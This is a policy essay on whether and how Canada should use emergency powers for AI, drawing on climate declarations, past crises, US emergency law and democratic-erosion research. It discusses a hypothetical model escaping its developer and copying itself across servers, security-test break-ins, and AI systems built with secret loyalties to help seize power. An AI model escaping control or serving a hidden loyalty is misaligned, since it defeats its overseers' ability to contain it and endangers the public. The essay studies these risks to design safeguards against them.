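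Most research on climate emergency declarations concerns local governments, which have made the great majority of them. *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser, 2021) described a gap between rhetoric and action. Climate Emergency UK, a campaign group, graded British councils on their climate work in 2023, by which time most had declared an emergency. The average score was 32%, though this partly reflects high standards, since campaigners chose the questions. The scores also don't show what the declarations caused, because councils that declare an emergency tend to care about climate change already and might have done the same work without declaring one.

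Declarations seem more useful when they give someone a task. In January 2019 Vancouver's city council declared a climate emergency and told its staff to return within about 90 days with ways to cut emissions faster. The staff did so, and in April the council approved targets for buildings and transport. When New Zealand's Parliament declared a climate emergency in December 2020, the government promised to make the public sector carbon neutral by 2025, a target it could miss but that voters could check.

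If the Canadian House of Commons votes on an AI emergency, MPs should ask which decision the government will make differently the next day. The motion could require the prime minister to name a lead department within 30 days and publish the results of an exercise within a year. It should also cover decisions that conflict with the declaration. The government wants more Canadian computing capacity, so it could easily declare an AI emergency and approve a giant data centre the next day. The approval might be sensible if the operator had agreed to isolate suspicious servers on request. Without such a condition, it would resemble the approval of the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion in June 2019, the day after the House declared a climate emergency.

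### Three crises that had already begun

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding international rules for AI before something goes badly wrong. The US and China each want to win, other countries want access to the technology, and international bodies have little power to enforce rules. The researchers therefore looked at what governments did during three past crises and what lasted afterwards. Governments extended or improvised some networks under pressure, but responses worked best where institutions, experts and ways of monitoring the problem already existed.

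During the financial crisis of 2007-08, central banks and finance ministries already had legal powers, staff and experience of working together. They lent to banks and guaranteed deposits within weeks. The G20 became the main forum for coordinating economic policy, and governments created the Financial Stability Board, the model for Mark Carney's proposed technology board. The Financial Stability Board itself replaced a weaker body, the Financial Stability Forum. A later reform used a kind of trigger that would suit AI. Regulators score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

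In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In England it affected over a third of the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and other services, and it cost the NHS £92 million. Some trusts switched off their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated much of the response, helped by informal contacts with private companies, but an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack.

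Britain's response to WannaCry was partly lucky. The attack led Britain to centralize its handling of cyber crises, but it produced few international changes because no international body was responsible for dealing with such attacks.

COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry but led to few lasting arrangements for international cooperation. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make countries follow its advice. Governments competed for vaccines and argued about the virus's origin. The pandemic agreement countries adopted in 2025 leaves important commitments on vaccines and funding vague or non-binding.

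Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if it hurts all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Three cases are too few to prove this, and the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. The pattern is plausible, and if it holds, the escaped-model scenario is less likely to produce good rules. The model came from an American company, so other countries could blame the US. The cause of the crisis might stay disputed for weeks. National AI safety institutes already do research together, but they have no joint authority to issue orders.

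Y2K is a partial exception to the researchers' pessimism, because governments cooperated before the harm came. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998, and Koskinen guessed that half of the delegates did not know why they were there. Six months later, more than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, and nearly all of those countries had begun serious work. But no country gained an advantage over its rivals by leaving its computers unrepaired, whereas a country that slows its AI development might fall behind. The example therefore applies better to sharing warnings and repairs than to agreeing on a pause.

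Canada can prepare for when other countries become willing to act. American officials finished drafting a plan to reduce a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigerators years before countries agreed to it in 2016, which sped up the agreement. Canada could likewise draft a short agreement on escaped AI models that covers whom to call and how to shut down servers simultaneously.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

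| Case | Deadline | Ownership | Reversibility | International spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Unknown; the Allies feared a German bomb | Governments | A state can close a plant but cannot undo an explosion | Slow; required scarce ore and huge plants |
| Year 2000 problem | 1 January 2000 | Mostly private companies | Engineers could repair most failures | The same flaw existed worldwide, but failures stayed mostly local |
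| Climate change | No single date | Public and private, in every country | Very slow | Emissions anywhere warm the whole planet |
| 2007-08 financial crisis | Days, once banks began to fail | Mostly private banks | Economies recovered, at great cost | Weeks, through credit markets |
| WannaCry | Hours | Public and private computers | Mostly, for organizations with backups | 100 countries in a day |
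| COVID-19 | Days to weeks | Nobody owned the virus | Vaccines reduced later deaths | Most of the world within months |
| Frontier AI | Unknown | A few private companies | A pause is reversible; an escape might not be | Possibly minutes, if a model copies itself |

No single earlier case is a good model for frontier AI, which has an unknown deadline like the atomic project, is mostly privately owned like the systems at risk from Y2K, and moves at a speed closer to WannaCry's.

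The atomic committee's history suggests that the people who judge whether AI is safe should not also be responsible for promoting it. Canada has not yet separated these roles. The Canadian AI Safety Institute belongs to the industry department, which wants more companies to use AI. Moving the institute out of the department, or giving its head the right to report directly to Parliament, would cost little and not require declaring an emergency.

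Canada could copy the Y2K working groups for each industry and the legal protection for companies that shared information honestly. It could also have one industry check another, for example by asking hospitals to test whether their cloud provider can isolate a server. Unlike Koskinen's council, an AI task force will have no obvious day on which to close, so Parliament should set dates on which members decide whether it is still needed.

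A narrower lesson from the climate declarations is that a motion should name an official, a task and a date. The Chatham House cases are most useful for deciding the order of work. Canada should first assign emergency duties to existing bodies, such as the Cyber Centre and the AI Safety Institute, and create a new organization only if an exercise reveals a job that none of them can do.

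## What could go wrong, and which safeguards help?

In 1946 Canada's Parliament turned wartime control of uranium into a federal power with no end date. Critics of emergency government expect emergency powers over AI to become permanent too. They also worry that governments will use these powers too early, hide what they do with them or turn them against opponents. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

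### Using the powers before there is an emergency

Frazier (2026) warned that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. He made the argument in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which he wrote in October for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. When such powers rest on a forecast, it is hard to tell when they should end, because a year without a catastrophe does not show that the danger has passed.

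Recent American history gives Frazier some support. Most US emergencies impose sanctions on foreigners under IEEPA, the law on threats from abroad. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), presidents used to declare other kinds of emergency rarely, in response to sudden events such as the 9/11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Donald Trump departed from this practice in 2019, when he declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Illegal crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

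*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that in the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as any recent predecessor did in four or eight years. This is a rough measure because it counts any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". Diamond's clearest example is the energy emergency of January 2025, which cited the power needs of new technology. The administration said the country lacked energy, but it also tried to block wind power.

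Frazier's warning applies much more strongly to a declaration covering AI development in general than to action against an escaped model. The best reply to him is that a government cannot always wait for harm, least of all after a model has escaped. But a government responding to an escape would be acting on evidence about a particular model already running outside its developer's control.

### Emergencies that never end

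The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists more than 40 national emergencies in force in the United States on 24 June 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. At least a dozen were more than 20 years old. In September, Trump renewed the emergency declared after 9/11 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). The list also includes Joe Biden's 2023 emergency over Chinese progress in AI and other technologies, which Trump renewed in August 2025.

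US presidents keep declaring new national emergencies. On 26 August 2026, Trump declared one over the security of the electricity grid (The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026), six years after declaring another on the same subject.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because most of the old emergencies support sanctions on named foreign people and governments, and few Americans notice them. Some emergencies also end. Congress and President Biden ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, and the 2009 swine flu emergency seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it. But both pandemics faded, while AI development will probably continue.

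Canadian law is stricter, and after nine days cabinet gave up the emergency powers it used against the convoy protests. The permanent task force that AIGS proposes is also less worrying than a permanent emergency declaration, because a committee that lasts for decades may waste ministers' time but has no power to freeze bank accounts.

### Does emergency rule weaken democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk of erosion in a given year were 2% without a state of emergency, for example, it would be 3.5% with one.

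Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) reports a study that measured democratic erosion using data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden, which asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries. The researchers found 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They matched these cases to records of declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a serious decline, 86% of the democracies eventually collapsed, but that figure excludes emergencies that passed without a decline.

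The study cannot show that emergencies cause the erosion. A coup attempt or an insurgency can lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already wants to rule alone also has more reason to declare an emergency. In an earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) called emergencies a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy that might also speed up its decline. They put the increase in risk at 59%, and the change to 75% a year later suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on how they set up the analysis.

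*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism is less likely to weaken a democracy through emergency powers than through the growth of a repressive state apparatus or a turn to populist politics. If the same holds for AI, a large new surveillance agency would be a bigger concern than a 30-day emergency declaration.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether emergency powers save lives. They scored constitutions on six points, three for how easily a government can declare an emergency and three for the powers it then gains. They compared these scores with deaths from natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for how many people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the government more power, and the power to suspend basic rights accounted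 for most of this result. Serious disasters also did more harm to basic rights where an emergency gave the government more power.

The death toll did not clearly depend on whether a government had declared an emergency. This weakens the case that the powers themselves caused deaths, because unused powers should do little damage. Countries with ruthless governments may have both stronger emergency clauses and worse rescue services. The study is still evidence against the assumption that broader powers produce a better response. In an AI emergency, the power to censor news would not help a technician find a copied model.

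### An arms race and more secrecy

If governments treat AI as a matter of national survival, they may race to build it. The best-known recent case for a security approach is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue against a secret American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China would notice and might sabotage it. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain every country, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

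In their account, a country that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the project. If those failed, it could attack power plants or bomb data centres. The authors wanted governments to make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to strengthen American chip manufacturing.

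The nuclear comparison is weak. A country can see a missile launch, but it may not know how close a rival's laboratory is to a breakthrough, and a wrong guess could start a war. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this plan has countries strike first. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, who were among the early critics, doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a rival's programme. Canada would also be at risk, because a huge data centre in Alberta that trained models for an American laboratory could become a target.

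Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power, racing towards it would give rivals a reason to attack and leave the leader less time to keep the system under control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), questioned the evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence. Jinghan Zeng, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), found that Beijing had used the language of security to mobilize local governments, companies and the public behind AI. He thought this might undermine China's own goals for the technology.

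Secrecy is a more immediate problem. Anthropic published its assessment of the 2026 break-ins during security tests, so other laboratories could check for the same misconfiguration. If a government had classified that assessment, those laboratories might not have known to look.

Defenders of the security approach can answer that they didn't start the race, since companies already compete to build these systems. Intelligence agencies can also help protect model weights from theft. Hendrycks and his co-authors meant to discourage bids for dominance. An emergency plan limited to detection and containment should alarm other countries less than a national programme to build superintelligence, particularly if Canada shares the plan with them.

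### Advanced AI in very few hands

An emergency could give a small group control of the most capable AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a group might use it to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, and soldiers or officials can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would have much less to fear from refusal.

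The researchers described three ways this could happen. Developers could build military or government AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that its other users could not detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

A badly designed emergency power could make any of these easier. If cabinet took over a laboratory and classified its work, a handful of officials would have the exclusive access that worries these researchers. A government with the power to shut down data centres could also silence people, for example by claiming that a dangerous model was running on the servers that hosted an opposition party's website.

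This is still a forecast, since nobody has used AI to carry out a coup of this kind. But a few company executives, whom voters cannot remove, already control frontier AI. Emergency government could reduce that concentration if it brought in opposition parties, provinces and independent testers. Davidson and his colleagues similarly recommended that several institutions have access to the most capable systems, that independent auditors check models for secret loyalties, and that rules forbid AI from helping anyone seize power. The "CERN for AGI" that AIGS lists as an option would need such rules from the start, because a shared laboratory that led the field would give great power to whoever gained control of it.

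### A false alarm

Acting on a false alarm can do harm too. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The government ended the program after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

False alarms may also make people respond less to the next warning. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Tornado warnings are far more common than AI emergencies would be, so these percentages don't apply to AI, but false alarms would plausibly weaken people's response there too.

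Some commentators already think the AI warnings are exaggerated. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compared them to the reaction to COVID-19. If a minister closed a data centre over a suspected copy that turned out to be harmless software, and clinics lost access to their records for a day, Lind's readers would feel vindicated. The next cloud company that officials called might ask for proof before suspending anything.

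Missing a real emergency could be far worse than responding to a false alarm, so officials should still act on incomplete evidence when the first step is small and reversible.

### Narrow triggers

A narrow trigger limits both premature action and false alarms, because officials must point to something that has happened. Proposals to shut down AI in an emergency often lack one. California and members of Congress put forward several such proposals in one week of November 2026. None was yet law when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticized them for leaving their triggers undefined.

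A strict legal definition does not by itself keep an emergency trigger narrow. Since 1977, the US International Emergency Economic Powers Act has required an "unusual and extraordinary threat", yet presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under it. Canada's legal definition of a security threat also did not stop cabinet from invoking the Emergencies Act over the convoy protests. An AI trigger would be harder to stretch if someone outside cabinet had to confirm that it had been met. If a model escaped, that person could be a technical expert who does not work for the developer and whom ministers cannot dismiss for giving an unwelcome answer. If the expert could not be reached within an hour, ministers might be allowed to act alone for a day.

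### Sunset clauses

Sunset clauses are meant to keep emergencies from outlasting their cause by ending a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When V-Dem rated governments' responses to COVID-19, it counted "expansion of executive power without sunset clause and oversight" as a violation of democratic standards (V-Dem).

Legislators often renew powers without much thought. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after 9/11, set end dates for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. But the end date on one of the other two proved useful. The government had used that provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, critics used the approaching deadline to win limits on the practice in 2015. Congress let the provision lapse in 2020.

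A government can also move emergency powers into ordinary law. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. It ended the state of emergency in November 2017, just after parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into a permanent anti-terrorism law. A Canadian AI law could make this harder by requiring an independent review before any temporary power became permanent.

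In the United States, the president can renew an emergency alone, and the burden wrongly falls on Congress to stop it. Law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by the courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). They call many existing emergency powers "near-blank checks" in a summary on Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin sees an opportunity for reform now.

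The idea has support in both parties. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended most emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. It passed committees in both chambers in late 2024 with only one vote against, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. It went no further, and the foundation noted that nobody had reintroduced it in the following Congress. Diamond expects Trump to veto any such bill.

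### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a stronger kind of sunset for emergencies after terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months, and each later renewal would need a larger majority than the last.

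| Period | Approval needed | Votes in Canada's House of Commons (343 seats) | Votes in the US Senate (100 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None |
| Next two months | Simple majority | 172 | 51 |
| Two months after that | 60% | 206 | 60 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 241 | 70 |
| Each further two months | 80% | 275 | 80 |

These figures count every seat. If the rule counted only votes cast, a government could win with fewer when members were absent.

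The scheme would quickly force a Canadian prime minister to seek support from rivals. In the April 2025 election, the Liberals, Bloc Québécois, New Democrats and Greens won 199 seats between them, enough for the first vote but seven short of the 206 needed for the second. A Liberal government would therefore need some Conservative votes after about two months. After six months, any 69 members could end the emergency. The House approved the convoy declaration by 185 votes to 151, or 55% of the votes cast, which would have been enough for the first vote but not the second.

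At present, 34 US senators can keep an emergency in force by upholding the president's veto, whereas 21 could end it under the last stage of Ackerman's proposal.

Ackerman's plan deals well with endless emergencies and with a governing party that abuses its majority. It does less for a regional minority, because the Bloc's 22 members could not block a renewal alone at any stage. It could also end powers that a country still needed. If copies of a model were still turning up after seven months, a fifth of the House could stop the search. By then, Parliament would have had half a year to pass an ordinary law for the search, which is roughly what he wanted to encourage.

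Large majorities are also easier to get when people are frightened. In July 2016, eight months into a state of emergency, the French National Assembly voted 489 to 26 to extend it after a truck attack in Nice. About 85% of all members voted in favour, enough to pass even Ackerman's final test.

South Africa's constitution lets the National Assembly first extend a state of emergency by a majority vote, but later extensions need 60%. When COVID-19 arrived, the government avoided this rule by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister renewed the declaration month by month for two years. An AI emergency law would need to prevent this kind of workaround, for instance by applying the same voting rule to any order that isolates servers for more than two months.

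### Courts, inquiries and public reports

Judges can stop a government from using powers it does not have, as the US Supreme Court did with Trump's tariffs in 2026, but they are less willing to question whether an emergency exists. Diamond explains that American courts often treat this as a political question, even though declaring an emergency is the only meaningful condition for using nearly 100 statutory provisions. A judge reviewing the use of those provisions may therefore have no legal standard left to apply. Diamond wants courts to examine the facts more closely when a government has a record of bad faith. A Trump-appointed judge did this when she blocked a National Guard deployment in Oregon that she called "untethered to facts".

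Courts have also failed badly under pressure, as in 1944, when the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. They are slow too. The first Canadian ruling against the convoy declaration came almost two years after the nine-day emergency ended. If a model escaped, a judge would have to review an order within days and would need help with the technical evidence. Canada already uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to challenge secret evidence in some immigration cases, and a special advocate could do the same for a cloud company whose servers the government had shut down.

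An independent inquiry is better at finding out why a false alarm happened or what officials kept secret. But inquiries depend on willing witnesses and wide terms of reference. The convoy inquiry lacked willing witnesses, and Australia's pandemic inquiry had narrow terms of reference. After an AI emergency, the evidence might also be gone, because companies routinely delete old logs. The first emergency order should automatically trigger a duty to preserve them.

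Public reports help limit secrecy and keep powers from drifting from their purpose, provided somebody reads them. The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for more than four decades Congress did not do so. Trump renewed the energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. A useful report on AI powers would list how many servers officials isolated, how often they were wrong and what harm the mistakes caused. Ministers could delay publishing details that might help another model escape, but they shouldn't be able to delay the totals.

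### The risk of having no plan

Avoiding emergency planning for AI because of these objections is also dangerous, since ministers facing a sudden threat will use whatever law they have. In October 1970, after separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister, Canada's only emergency statute was the War Measures Act, which Parliament had written for world wars. Pierre Trudeau's government invoked it, and police arrested nearly 500 people, most of whom they released without charge. Partly in response, Parliament passed the narrower Emergencies Act in 1988.

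Governments can also rule by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government in India used presidential orders and other quasi-emergency measures in 2018 and 2019, which amounted to undeclared rule by executive decree. Refusing to write an emergency law for AI does not prevent emergency measures, and a country that refuses may lose the time limits and votes that such a law would have imposed. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos favour wider use of emergency powers outside national security, but they also present their framework as restrictive and would keep court review and sunset provisions.

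In the 1952 steel case, however, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", and the American record since 2019 suggests he was right.

Jackson's warning is about extraordinary powers, but much of the preparation for an escaped model doesn't require them. Under existing law, officials can test a night telephone line, map which hospitals depend on which data centres and rehearse with cloud companies. Doing this well would give ministers fewer occasions to claim that only an extraordinary power will work. Existing law mostly falls short when a provider refuses to isolate a server, and Parliament can write a power for that case calmly, before an emergency.
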